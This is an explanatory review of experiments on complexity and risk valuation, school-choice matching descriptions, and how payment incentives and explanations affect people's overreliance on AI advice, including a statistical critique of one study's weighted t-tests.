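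In the main experiment, 184 people recruited online valued 12 sets of boxes as lotteries and 12 as mirrors. They distorted the values of both in almost the same way. The pattern of overvaluing unlikely gains and undervaluing likely ones, and doing the reverse for losses, was about 97% as strong for mirrors as for lotteries, and only 14% of people showed it for lotteries alone. The extra weight on losses was about 80% as strong for mirrors. People who distorted lottery values more also tended to distort mirror values more (a correlation of 0.62). Oprea concluded that much of what economists call risk preference consists of mistakes caused by complexity, meaning the difficulty of working out a value.

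Participants had little financial reason to take care. They made their choices in price lists, and one person in five was paid according to a single row from one of 28 lists. Valuing a $2.50 mirror at $7.50 therefore cost a participant well under a cent on average. Oprea reports similar results for a separate group of 113 students who had higher stakes and more training.

### Dropping participants who made errors

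Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity Comment*, argue that participants valued lotteries and mirrors similarly because the experiment was confusing. Before valuing the boxes, participants answered questions about a set in which half the boxes held $16 and half held nothing. In four questions about the lottery and four about the mirror, they chose 0%, 50% or 100% as the chance of receiving $16, $8, $4 or nothing. The correct answers included 50% for both $16 and nothing in the lottery, and 100% for $8 in the mirror. Anyone who answered wrongly tried again until they were right.

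Three-quarters of participants made at least one error. Answering all eight questions without an error is a strict standard, since someone with an 84% chance of getting each one right has only a 25% chance of getting them all right. But roughly a quarter of participants made six or more errors, counting repeated attempts at the same question.

Some participants also gave valuations that make no sense under any theory of risk, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of it. Uri Simonsohn, one of the critics, writes on the research blog Data Colada that 21% of Oprea's participants did this, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments. Even among those who made no errors on the questions, 12.4% did.

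When Banki and colleagues dropped everyone who had made an error, the similarity between lotteries and mirrors seemed to disappear. The median participant in the remaining quarter valued mirrors correctly and lotteries as prospect theory predicts.

Careless answers can produce the pattern that prospect theory predicts. Someone who picks a value at random between $0 and $25 will choose $12.50 on average. That is $10 more than the expected value of a 10% chance of $25 and $10 less than the expected value of a 90% chance. Suppose each lottery has a "mirror" that pays its expected value for certain, and that 70% of people value both mirrors correctly while 30% answer at random. The average values will be $5.50 and $19.50, as if people overweighted small chances and underweighted large ones. The median values will still be correct, at $2.50 and $22.50.

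In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea argues that the critics' result depends on their switch from averages to medians. Among participants who made no errors on the questions, average mirror values differed from the correct ones in the direction prospect theory predicts, on every task he examined (p < 0.001 for each). The correlation between people's lottery and mirror errors also remained about as strong. He considers the median misleading because it doesn't reflect which way the other valuation errors lean. Among people who made only one or two errors on the questions, even the median mirror value was distorted.

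The averages show that mistakes remained, but the example above shows that a careless minority could have produced them. Oprea also points out that about 75% of wrong valuations leaned in the direction of prospect theory. Random answers would lean that way 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the chance involved, so this pattern doesn't distinguish carelessness from a shared mental shortcut. The medians show that most people in the selected group could value a mirror correctly, but not how many mistakes people make with lotteries, which may be harder to value.

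### Misunderstanding or too little effort

Oprea also disputes that the questions measured confusion. He wrote them to teach people the payment rules by correcting their mistakes, and participants had no incentive to get them right first time, so they could save effort by guessing and waiting for the correction. Three of the mirror questions could reveal whether someone was mistaking a mirror for a lottery. The error rate on these three fell by more than half between the first and the last, which suggests that the teaching worked. Only 10% of participants made an error consistent with that confusion on all three, and only 46% of all errors on mirror questions were of this kind.

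People who made more errors on the questions also distorted lotteries and mirrors more, by similar amounts. If they had mainly been mistaking mirrors for lotteries, only their mirror values should have become more distorted. Oprea takes this as evidence that the questions mostly measured effort. The results from the students with extra training also support this, because their mirror values still leaned in the direction prospect theory predicts even though they answered another 12 questions with few errors.

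These points weaken the claim that three-quarters of participants misread the task, but carelessness is still a likely cause of many errors. Oprea treats low effort as one way people respond to complexity, while Simonsohn calls its effects measurement error. Both agree that such errors can look like the preferences a researcher is trying to measure. They disagree about how much the errors in this experiment, which used unfamiliar mirrors and produced many incoherent answers, can explain the results of earlier experiments.

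Oprea's online participants may have included both people who misread the rule and people who understood it but didn't bother to do the sum. Dropping everyone who made an error removes both groups. Those who remain answered eight unpaid questions correctly at the first attempt, so they are probably more careful and better with numbers than the rest. They would be more likely to value mirrors correctly even if everyone understood the rules. In Zurich, the students who passed the checks also scored higher on a test of abstract reasoning. If people distort the value of lotteries because lotteries are hard to value, dropping those who find them hard removes the effect that Oprea was trying to measure.

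The result can depend on which participants researchers exclude. Oprea tried narrower rules, such as removing only people whose errors consistently suggested that they had mistaken mirrors for lotteries. Under each rule, the median mirror value was distorted in the direction prospect theory predicts for lotteries. Researchers can reduce the influence of this choice by setting the rule before they see the data, but the people who pass will still differ from those who fail.

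Experiments with simpler questions have not resolved the disagreement either. A choice between $2.50 for certain and a 10% chance of $25 needs little explanation, and random answers would split evenly, so they wouldn't produce the pattern prospect theory predicts. George Wu, another critic, found large differences between lotteries and mirrors using choices of this kind. But Oprea cites a 2023 experiment by Ferdinand Vieider in which choices between mirrors were nearly identical to choices between lotteries.

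### Explaining why a truthful ranking is safe

A more reliable way to study misreading is to randomly assign participants to different instructions and count everyone's answers, including those of people who fail the comprehension check. Suppose that with the old instructions, 40 out of 100 people pass the check. Of these, 36 answer the task correctly, as do 12 of the 60 who fail. With the new instructions, another 40 people pass, and 20 of them answer correctly, along with 4 of the 20 who still fail. Total correct answers rise from 48 to 60, but accuracy among those who pass falls from 90% to 70% because the new instructions have brought weaker participants into that group. A researcher who excluded everyone who failed would wrongly conclude that the new instructions made people less accurate.

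Procedures for assigning students to schools suit such experiments because small differences in the rules change what a sensible person should do. In deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley described in 1962, students rank the schools and each school ranks the students by priority. Every student first applies to her top choice. A school with too many applicants provisionally keeps those with the highest priority and rejects the rest, who apply to their next choices. Each school then compares any new applicants with those it has kept, and may reject someone it had provisionally accepted. The places become final only when no school rejects anyone.

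Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara are applying to three schools with one place each. Ana and Ben prefer North, then South, then East. Cara prefers South, then North, then East. Ben has the highest priority at North and Ana has the highest at South. Ana applies to North, loses to Ben and moves on to South, which admits her in place of Cara. Applying to North first didn't hurt her chances at South. If she had cautiously put South first, she would still have got South, but she would have missed North if Ben had gone elsewhere.

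Caution would make sense under a different procedure, immediate acceptance, in which the places schools give out in each round are final. South would then accept Cara while Ana was applying to North, and Ana would end up at East. A student who mistakes deferred acceptance for immediate acceptance may therefore have what seems a good reason to leave out a popular school, much like the card seller who thinks she is in a first-price auction.

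Ana may understand every step of the procedure and still not see that honesty is safe. Economists call a procedure strategyproof if nobody can do better by misreporting her preferences, whatever the others do. Ashlagi and Gonczarowski showed in 2018 that procedures such as deferred acceptance are generally not *obviously* strategyproof, a stricter standard which requires that the worst possible result of honesty be at least as good as the best possible result of departing from it. A student who doesn't know her priority can easily imagine an honest ranking ending badly and a cautious one ending well.

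*Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms* (Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas, 2022) studies descriptions that make the reason for honesty easier to see. Ana, for example, could learn that the other students' rankings and the schools' priorities determine which schools are open to her, and that she will get whichever of these she ranks highest. In her case, South and East are open and North is not. Her own ranking can't change which schools are open. It only determines which of them she gets, so she has no reason to misstate her preferences. The same approach works for the $2 card. The draw sets an offer that the seller can't influence, and her price only determines whether she takes the offer or keeps the card. The Zurich price list came close to this by having participants consider each possible offer separately.

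The same researchers, with Guy Ishai, studied the question in the laboratory. *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants* (Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues, 2024) treats the procedure and its strategyproofness as two separate things to explain. The Zurich results suggest why this matters, since most of the students who mispriced the card could still calculate their payoffs. A quiz that asks participants to work out who gets which school tests whether they understand the procedure. To test whether they understand strategyproofness, an experimenter has to ask whether a false ranking could ever get them a better school.

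Truthful ranking should be measured separately from understanding, because the two don't always occur together. Some people rank truthfully out of habit, just as most of Healy and Kagel's participants answered honestly under a formula that rewarded exaggeration. Others may understand that honesty is safe and still misreport. Dreyfuss, Heffetz and Rabin proposed in 2022 that aversion to disappointment may explain some of these rankings. A student who ranks an unlikely school first begins to hope for it and feels a loss if it rejects her, so she may prefer not to rank it first. Clearer instructions would not change her ranking, because she already understands them.

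## Higher stakes for people who receive AI advice

People who receive AI advice can check it or simply accept it. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people weigh the effort of checking against the risk of accepting an error. In five studies, 731 online participants solved mazes with help from a simulated AI.

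Each maze had four possible exits, only one of which connected to the start. The AI suggested an exit, and participants could accept it or choose another. The researchers wrote the suggestions in advance and normally made 80% of them right, because people in pilot studies found the correct exit 83.5% of the time on their own. They measured overreliance as the share of wrong suggestions that participants accepted. Someone who ignored the AI and guessed at random would match a quarter of its wrong suggestions. Participants practised with feedback, but received none during the main task and never learned how accurate the AI was.

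### The cost of checking a maze

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people choose between relying on the AI, which takes almost no effort, and either solving the task themselves or verifying the AI's answer. They pick whichever seems more worth the effort. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance only if it makes checking the answer much easier than doing the task. Earlier experiments mostly found that explanations didn't reduce overreliance, and the researchers suspect that those explanations saved too little effort. For example, reading an AI's reasons for its answer to a comprehension question can take as much effort as reading the passage.

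Suppose a participant has to solve five large mazes, and the AI gives the wrong exit for one of them. Without an explanation, she has to solve all five herself to find the error. If the screen highlights the AI's path through each maze, she can quickly check whether the path crosses a wall, and then search for the right exit only in the maze where it does.

The results mostly fit this account. Highlighting the path did not detectably change overreliance on 10 by 10 mazes, which people could easily solve themselves, but it reduced overreliance on 50 by 50 mazes. The researchers had also expected a reduction on 25 by 25 mazes, but did not find a clear one. Written directions ("left, up, right") were harder to follow and helped no more than no explanation. In a small exploratory study, the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong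 suggestion.

The researchers also estimated what the saved effort was worth to people by offering 76 participants a choice between a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and a maze with an explanation for fewer credits. On the medium mazes, where 100 credits were worth 10 cents, participants gave up about 19 more credits for highlighting than for written directions, so avoiding the harder explanation was worth roughly 2 cents to them. Because this amount is so small, even a bonus of a few cents could plausibly change whether people check the AI's suggestion.

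### One cent or fifty cents a maze

In Study 4, 114 people worked on the largest mazes. Half of them saw only the AI's suggestion, and the other half also saw its highlighted path. Everyone earned 1 cent for each correct maze in one half of the study and 50 cents in the other, in random order.

Participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they earned 50 cents for a correct maze. Vasconcelos and colleagues plot the overreliance rates and report the difference as 0.93 (95% credible interval 0.41 to 1.46), without stating a unit. The figure is almost certainly a difference in log-odds, the usual scale for yes-or-no outcomes. It can't be in percentage points, because the interval for a comparison in another of their studies reaches 154.

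On that reading, the odds that a given person accepted a wrong suggestion on a given maze were about 2.5 times as high at 1 cent as at 50 cents. Someone who would accept half of the wrong suggestions for 1 cent would accept about 28% for 50 cents, with an interval of roughly 19% to 40%. Highlighting the path had a larger effect (2.47 in log-odds), which would reduce the same person's overreliance from 50% to about 8%. Making the task easier reduced errors more than paying for accuracy did, as with probability problems restated as counts.

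The two effects might also reinforce each other, but the researchers estimated them in separate models, so their analysis doesn't show whether the bonus worked better when checking was easy.

The study also tested each person on few wrong suggestions. The description of the procedure implies that each participant saw four in 16 mazes, two at each bonus. Because everyone worked for both bonuses, some people may have saved their effort for the mazes with the higher one. No group worked for flat pay, so any difference between the bonuses could mean that the 50-cent bonus made people more careful than usual or that the 1-cent bonus made them less careful.

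Lower overreliance doesn't necessarily mean better decisions, because the bonus may also have made people reject more correct suggestions. Both of the study's hypotheses were about overreliance, so neither covered this possibility.

Vasconcelos and colleagues chose mazes after two earlier attempts to test similar predictions with questions about Wikipedia articles. They stopped both early because no large effect had appeared. They think the longer texts were still too easy, since many participants described skimming for keywords. This is plausible, but it means the support for their account comes from a task in which people can check for certain whether an answer is right. Few real explanations expose an error as clearly as a maze path that crosses a wall. A later experiment with raters who checked AI-written facts did not find the same benefit from bonuses.

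### Accountability and threatened losses

Employers often can't pay a bonus for each correct decision, because they don't know which decisions were correct. In *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Vasconcelos accepts that such bonuses might not work outside experiments, but suggests that making a task more engaging could have a similar effect.

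Holding people accountable is another way to raise the stakes. In 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether it reduces automation bias, in which people miss a problem because an automated aid doesn't report it, or follow the aid when it is wrong. Students using an aid in a simulated flight task made fewer such errors when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. This suggests that inattention caused some of the errors, although accountability adds social pressure as well as a reason to be accurate.

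Haduong and Smith (2024), in *Raising the Stakes*, asked workers on Mechanical Turk to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The workers gave a first answer, saw an AI's verdict, and then gave a final answer. One group received flat pay. Workers in the other group started one set of eight reviews with a possible bonus of $2 and lost 80 cents for each mistake. They started another set with a possible bonus of $1 and lost 10 cents for each mistake.

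Haduong and Smith's results only weakly support their conclusion that people used advice more appropriately when the stakes were high. Final accuracy was 48% on flat pay and 49% with threatened losses, about what guessing would achieve. Workers with high stakes were slightly more likely than those on flat pay to correct a wrong first answer after good advice. They were no better at keeping a right answer after bad advice, and workers with low stakes were slightly worse.

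The effect on accepting good advice was also tiny. Its rank-biserial correlation, a measure that runs from −1 to 1, was 0.023. This means that a randomly chosen result from the high-stakes condition would be better than one from flat pay only 2.3 percentage points more often than it would be worse. The reported p-value is 0.008, but with only 85 people, such a small difference would be very unlikely to produce a p-value that low unless the test counted each review as a separate observation. Such a test would overstate the evidence, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other.

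More effort may not have helped much on this task. The AI was a simple text classifier that was right 86% of the time on a larger test set, but the researchers chose reviews so that it was wrong on half of them. Workers who couldn't recognise fake reviews had no good way to tell when it was wrong. The payment rule may also have discouraged some of them. Workers lost the whole $2 bonus if they made three mistakes, and someone guessing on eight reviews makes at least three mistakes about 86% of the time.

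A second experiment, with 76 workers, added explanations that highlighted the words behind the AI's verdict. Accuracy was again 49%. Unlike a path through a maze, a highlighted word doesn't let anyone confirm that a verdict is right. One explanation, for instance, treated the word "is" as a sign of a genuine review. Workers facing small losses were again slightly worse at resisting bad advice than those on flat pay, and high stakes did not significantly improve the use of good advice.

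Neither experiment shows whether the threat of a loss works better than the promise of an equal gain, because no group received the same payments described as gains. The researchers also rejected about three-quarters of submissions, for reasons such as failed attention checks and the use of AI to write answers. The results therefore come from an unusually attentive minority of workers.

### When following the advice pays

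Higher stakes can also make people rely on AI more. *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues, 2024; final version in *Management Science*, January 2026) studied almost 1,500 people who estimated the nightly prices of Airbnb apartments in Vienna. Participants received flat pay, pay based on their own accuracy, or pay based on their rank against others. About two-thirds saw an algorithm's estimate after making their own and could then revise their answer.

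The researchers measured reliance by how far people moved towards the algorithm:

(final estimate − first estimate) / (algorithm's estimate − first estimate).

Someone who guesses 60, sees an estimate of 100 and changes her answer to 80 has moved halfway to the estimate, which gives a score of 0.5. Paying people for their individual accuracy raised this score by about 0.14 on the first apartment and 0.09 on later ones. Tournaments raised it by about 0.05 to 0.07.

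People who wanted to be accurate in this task should have relied mostly on the algorithm. In the formula that best predicted the true price, the algorithm's estimate had a weight of about 0.85 and the participant's own first guess had a weight of about 0.05. In the maze study, people were about as accurate as the AI and could sometimes check its answer, so wanting to be accurate gave them a reason to rely on it less.

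The result contrasts with older research. An earlier abstract, *Incentives, Framing, and Trust in AI*, cites experiments from 1986 and 1990 in which financial incentives led people to put in unproductive effort instead of using a helpful formula. The honours-prediction example in Camerer and Hogarth's review shows the same pattern. Pay makes people want to be right, but they may still misjudge whether they or the algorithm will be more accurate.

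Relying more on the algorithm did not clearly make the final estimates more accurate. Among people who saw its advice, neither form of performance pay consistently and significantly reduced error. The researchers suspect that large differences in people's first guesses, and in how far they moved toward the advice, hid a small benefit. When they recalculated the estimates as if everyone in the same condition had moved by the same fraction, individual performance pay did reduce errors. At every stage of the experiment, providing the algorithm's estimate reduced errors at least four times as much as either form of pay did.

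The researchers also told some participants that the algorithm's estimates incorporated advice from five people who knew Vienna's property market. Among participants on flat pay, this description raised reliance by about 0.09 on the first apartment and 0.04 to 0.05 on later ones. It made almost no difference among those paid for individual accuracy. So a description can change how much people trust advice without helping them judge a particular estimate.

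### Pay as a hidden difference between studies

An accuracy incentive can lead people to check AI advice or to copy it, depending on how good the advice is and how easily they can verify it. Readers comparing studies of AI advice therefore need to know what participants stood to gain from a correct answer. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies, published up to November 2023, in which online workers made decisions with AI help. Nine of the studies described neither a base payment nor a bonus.

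Of the other 88, 47 reported both a base payment and a bonus, and 5 reported only a bonus. That leaves 36 that reported only a base payment, although Kaur and colleagues count 41, which would bring the total to 93. Most researchers who reported an amount didn't explain how they chose it. A few cited the minimum wage or the recruitment platform's advice. Bonus rules varied widely. One study offered up to $1 for accurate forecasts, while another rewarded only the two participants who earned the most virtual money.

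Suppose one team tests an explanation on people with flat pay, and another tests a different explanation on people who earn a bonus for each right answer. If the second group accepts fewer wrong suggestions, either the explanation or the bonus may have caused the difference. Results can also differ between studies with identical bonuses if one uses an AI that is right 95% of the time and the other uses one that is right half the time. Kaur and colleagues propose a standard reporting template and a shared database of payment schemes, which would make such differences visible. Only experiments that vary pay can measure its effect, however.

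*Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives* (Chupak, Loeb and Makowsky, 2026) is one such experiment, a registered trial that began in 2026 with a planned 400 participants. They count objects in images under time limits, with AI recommendations that are right two-thirds of the time. A right answer earns 25 cents, and the penalty for a wrong one depends on the participant's group. The table shows what the penalties imply for a participant who can leave a task unanswered at no cost.

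| Penalty for a wrong answer | Stakes (right minus wrong) | Average earnings per task from copying the AI | Chance of being right needed to make answering worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 cents | 37.5 cents | 12.5 cents | 33% |
| 25 cents | 50 cents | 8.3 cents | 50% |
| 37.5 cents | 62.5 cents | 4.2 cents | 60% |

Copying the AI is profitable in every group, but a higher penalty increases the gain from catching its errors. A higher penalty also gives people a reason to skip tasks when they are unsure, so accuracy on the tasks they answer could rise even if they don't check more carefully.

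Participants do one set of 30 tasks with access to the AI and another set without it. The researchers record separately whether participants look at a recommendation and whether they press a button to fill it in, which may help distinguish consulting the AI from copying it. Before a third set, participants state how much they would pay for access, under the same Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism that most of Cason and Plott's card sellers got wrong. Some stated prices may therefore reflect confusion about the mechanism as well as the value of the advice.

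The researchers predict that people will attempt more tasks with the AI and will pay more for access when the penalty is higher. Their main hypotheses do not cover whether higher penalties reduce overreliance, although the data could help answer that. The registry entry, last updated on 15 September 2026, lists no results, and data collection was due to end on 7 October.

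## A bonus for deciding without the AI

A larger payment for right answers gives people more reason to check AI advice, as it did in the 50-cent mazes, but they earn just as much by copying a right answer as by working it out. In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026) tested a bonus that people could earn only by choosing to solve the problem themselves. They argue that even someone who knows exactly how reliable an AI is will accept too much of its advice, because doing so saves the effort of solving the problem.

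### When accepting advice pays

Their model comes from Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, who assume that a person either accepts the AI's answer or ignores it and solves the task herself. Let P_AI be the AI's chance of being right and P_H the person's chance if she solves the task. She earns γ for a right answer, loses β for a wrong one, and bears an effort cost of λ if she solves it. The two options are worth

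Accept: P_AI · γ − (1 − P_AI) · β

Solve: P_H · γ − (1 − P_H) · β − λ

She accepts if the top line is at least as large as the bottom one. Adding β to both lines and dividing by γ + β gives the rule

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β).

Suppose a worker earns 6p for a right answer, loses nothing for a wrong one, and has an 80% chance of solving the task herself. If she would want at least 0.6p for the effort (an assumed figure), she accepts the AI's answer once the AI is 70% reliable, because 0.8 − 0.6/6 = 0.7. With an AI that is 75% reliable, solving the task would raise her expected payment by only 0.3p, from 4.5p to 4.8p, so she accepts, and the employer gets answers that are right 75% of the time instead of 80%. Higher pay for right answers narrows the gap between her own accuracy and the AI reliability she will accept. At 60p for a right answer, she would accept only if the AI were at least 79%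 reliable.

Whether this is a mistake depends on whose interests count. Bansal and colleagues treat the person's effort as a loss to the person-AI team, so accepting the weaker answer can be the best choice. They used the model to argue that a slightly less accurate AI can be the better teammate if it is more reliable when people accept its answers. Holstein and colleagues call the same gap a misalignment of incentives. Their argument is strongest when a right answer is worth more to the employer than the employer pays for it. If it is worth exactly 6p, the employer has little reason to want someone to put in 0.6p worth of effort for a gain of 0.3p.

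Now add a bonus, θ, for choosing to solve the task and getting it right. Solving is then worth an extra P_H · θ, and the rule becomes

P_AI ≥ P_H + (θ · P_H − λ)/(γ + β).

A bonus of λ/P_H, or 0.75p in the example, exactly offsets the effort, so she accepts only if the AI is at least as reliable as she is. A larger bonus makes her turn down advice that is better than her own judgment.

### Three ways to spend the same money

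Holstein and colleagues recruited 180 US residents online and randomly assigned 60 to each of three pay schemes. Participants had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. For each photograph, they saw an AI's answer and its confidence, which had four levels from very low to very high. They then chose whether to accept the answer or classify the photograph themselves. Everyone received £1 for taking part and could earn up to £1.80 more. The researchers excluded anyone who twice failed a comprehension check on the payment rules.

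The researchers picked ten images on which earlier human annotators tended to do better than the AI, ten on which the AI tended to do better, and others on which the two did about equally well or badly. Overall, they expected people and the AI each to be right about half the time.

The table shows what participants earned under each scheme and how reliable the AI would have to be for the person in the example to accept its answer.

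| Scheme | Accepting a right answer | Solving correctly, AI confidence below 50% | Solving correctly, AI confidence 50% or more | Reliability needed to accept, low / high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 6p | 6p | 6p | 70% / 70% |
| Fixed bonus | 3p | 6p | 6p | 140% / 140% |
| Targeted bonus | 3p | 9p | 3p | 220% / 60% |

With the fixed bonus, she should solve the image herself even if the AI is certain to be right, because accepting its answer earns 3p and solving is worth 0.8 × 6p − 0.6p = 4.2p. The overshoot is smaller on harder images. If she had only a 50% chance of solving one, she would accept the AI's answer once its reliability reached 80%, which is still far above her own 50%.

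The fixed bonus scheme cut the pay for accepting a correct AI answer from 6p to 3p, while solving an image correctly still earned 6p. Keeping the maximum payment equal makes the schemes comparable in cost, but the experiment then can't separate the effect of rewarding independent work from the effect of paying less for accepted answers.

Holstein and colleagues set the fixed bonus by assuming that solving an image would take 20 seconds. At that speed, someone who solved every image would finish 15, get half right and earn 45p, the same as someone who accepted the AI's answers for all 30 images and got half right. But people with the fixed bonus accepted few answers and still finished about 27 images, or one every 11 seconds. The bonus was therefore too generous even by the researchers' own method.

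In the example, someone with an 80% chance of solving an image accepts the AI's answer too readily when the AI is 70% to 80% reliable, but the targeted scheme offers no bonus there. The scheme also halves the reward, which lowers her threshold for accepting to 60%. If the AI is 62.5% reliable, then without any bonus scheme she would solve the image herself, but with the targeted one she would accept the AI's answer. The targeted bonus corrects the model's bias only on images where both she and the AI are likely to fail.

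### What people accepted and got right

| | No bonus | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accepted the AI's answer** | | | |
| All images | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| AI does better | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| About equal | 48.5% | 17.7% | 32.4% |
| Humans do better | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| **Gave the right answer** | | | |
| All images | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| AI does better | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
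| About equal | 61.3% | 60.1% | 59.9% |
| Humans do better | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| **Images finished, out of 30** | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Holstein and colleagues conclude that both bonuses reduced overreliance, but that the fixed bonus lowered accuracy while the targeted bonus raised it. They report p < 0.001 for the overall differences in both acceptance and accuracy.

Acceptance of the AI's answers fell most on the images where the AI did better, by 44 and 21 percentage points, so the fall was not mainly a reduction in overreliance. On the images where humans did better, acceptance fell by only 7 and 9 points, because people without a bonus already rejected most of the AI's answers there.

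The researchers also compared images with and without a bonus within the targeted group. Participants accepted 10.1% of the AI's answers when a bonus was available and 45.2% when it wasn't. But the bonus was available only when the AI reported low confidence, and people would accept fewer of those answers even without a bonus. A fairer test would compare acceptance on the same images between people who could earn the bonus and people who couldn't.

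### Sixty people counted as thousands

The reported significance of the accuracy results is implausible. In a comparison of two equal groups, the t-statistic (the difference divided by its standard error) is roughly

t ≈ d × √(n/2),

where d is the difference in standard deviations and n is the number of people in each group. A t of about 2 is the usual threshold for significance. The targeted bonus changed accuracy by d = 0.087, so with 60 people per group, t should be about 0.5. Holstein and colleagues report 5.04.

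The likely cause is their weighting. Some participants finished more images than others, so the researchers gave more weight to people whose results they considered more precise. Each person's weight was

n_i / [s_i(1 − s_i)],

where n_i is the number of images she finished and s_i is her share of right answers or, in the analysis of reliance, of accepted ones. Someone who finished 25 images and got 65% right has a weight of 25 / (0.65 × 0.35), or about 110. Sixty such people have a total weight of about 6,600. If a program takes that total as the number of people in the group, t becomes 0.087 × √(6,600/2), or 5.0, almost exactly the published figure. The same calculation for the fixed bonus gives about −5.9, and the paper has −6.01.

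*Weights in statistics* (2020), a blog post, explains how this mistake can arise. A weight of 10 can mean that an observation is ten times as precise as one with a weight of 1, or that it stands for ten identical observations. Both meanings give the same average but different standard errors. Some software accepts only one of them. The weighted t-test in statsmodels, a Python package, assumes that the weights add up to the sample size. Holstein and colleagues don't name their software, so this is only one possible cause of the error.

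The next table repeats the calculation for the main comparisons. The corrected values do not come from Holstein and colleagues, and they are approximate because they rely on the published effect sizes, which use the same weights.

| Comparison with no bonus | Effect size (d) | Published t | Approximate t with 60 people per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, fixed bonus | −0.10 | −6.0 | −0.6 |
| Accuracy, targeted bonus | 0.09 | 5.0 | 0.5 |
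| Accuracy where humans do better, targeted bonus | 0.25 | 9.7 | 1.4 |
| Accuracy where the AI does better, targeted bonus | 0.26 | 12.8 | 1.4 |
| Acceptance, fixed bonus | −1.59 | −133.5 | −8.7 |
| Acceptance, targeted bonus | −1.34 | −97.1 | −7.3 |
| Acceptance where humans do better, fixed bonus | −0.27 | −13.1 | −1.5 |
| Acceptance where humans do better, targeted bonus | −0.45 | −20.3 | −2.4 |

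None of the accuracy results remains significant. The approximate 95% interval for the targeted bonus's overall effect runs from a loss of 3 percentage points to a gain of 5. On the images where humans do better, the gain of 7.4 points has an interval from −3 to 18, so the effect could be large or absent. A separate check based on sample sizes supports this. Each group gave roughly 1,400 to 1,600 answers, so even if every answer were independent, the difference between two groups' accuracy would have a standard error of nearly 2 points, which is larger than either overall difference.

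The overall fall in acceptance remains clearly statistically significant after adjusting for the two comparisons with the no-bonus group. The targeted bonus's effect on overreliance remains narrowly significant, with a p-value of about 0.03, but the fixed bonus's effect does not.

The weights also distort the averages. Someone who accepted one answer out of 25 gets over six times the weight of someone who accepted half. A simple average of these two people's acceptance rates is 27%, but the weighted average is about 10%. The fixed-bonus group's overall acceptance rate of 13.0% is lower than its rate for each of the three kinds of image, which would be impossible with an ordinary average if people saw a similar mix of images. Averaging the three rates gives acceptance of about 48% without a bonus, 21% with the fixed bonus and 33% with the targeted bonus.

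With the same averaging, accuracy is 64.2%, 64.1% and 68.1%. The fixed bonus no longer appears to do harm, and the benefit of the targeted bonus rises from 1 percentage point to about 4. These figures still include weighted results, so they are no more trustworthy than the published ones. An unweighted analysis of each person's answers would show which set of figures is closer to the truth.

### Choosing to solve, then giving the AI's answer

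Participants could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to solve an image themselves, so they could choose to solve it, copy the AI's answer and collect the bonus if it was right. When a bonus is available, this earns more on average than accepting the AI's answer, though it takes a few extra clicks. If the AI is 90% reliable, accepting earns an average of 2.7p under the fixed bonus, while choosing to solve and copying the answer earns 5.4p. The model leaves out this option because it treats solving as independent work.

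Holstein and colleagues report in their main text that the rate of solving a problem and then giving the AI's answer was 38% with the fixed bonus, 27% with the targeted bonus and 17% with no bonus. An appendix table lists the rates as 45%, 32% and 17%. The difference between the fixed bonus and no bonus is large in both sets, and with 60 people per group, the published effect size implies a t statistic of about 9.

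Matching answers don't prove that anyone copied, since people who solve an image honestly will often agree with an AI that is right. People with a bonus also solved many more images, which gave them more chances to agree. Accuracy on the images where the AI did better is more revealing. Earlier annotators had mostly disagreed about these images, and the selection method implies that the AI was right on all of them. If so, people without a bonus were right on about 30% of those they chose to solve, compared with about 77% of those that people with the fixed bonus chose to solve. (These shares are rough, because they combine differently weighted averages.)

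People without a bonus presumably solved these images mainly when they doubted the AI, which explains part of the gap. An honest participant may also recognise a blurred bear more easily after reading the word "bear". But some participants described gaming the bonus. One wrote that they would tend to choose to solve the image themselves even when the AI was right, to be paid more.

Copying in this way needn't make answers less accurate, but it makes the employer's information about who did the work less reliable. Acceptance fell sharply, yet many of the supposedly independent answers may have come from the AI. Holstein and colleagues write that gaming offered no advantage under the targeted bonus, but it did on the images that carried the bonus. With an AI that is 37.5% reliable, choosing to solve and then copying the AI's answer earned an average of 3.4p, compared with 1.1p for accepting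 it. The targeted scheme made copying less attractive by withholding the bonus when the AI was probably right.

An employer who wants independent answers could ask for them before showing the AI's, as Greiner and colleagues did with apartment prices. People would then have to work out every answer themselves, even when the AI is almost certainly right.

### More mental effort and fewer images

The results on speed and mental load don't depend on the faulty weights. The targeted group rated the task as more demanding than the group without a bonus did, by an average of 0.40 points over the latter's 4.18 (p = 0.027). The number of images finished also differed between the three schemes (p = 0.023), most clearly between the two bonuses. People on the fixed bonus finished about 14% more images than people on the targeted one. The targeted group finished 1.7 fewer images than the group without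 a bonus, but the 95% interval runs from 4.1 fewer to 0.8 more.

Holstein and colleagues estimate that mental load accounts for 26% of that slowdown. The interval around this share runs from −154% to 225%, so we can conclude almost nothing about how much load mattered. Participants rated their mental load after the task, and running out of time may have made the task seem more demanding.

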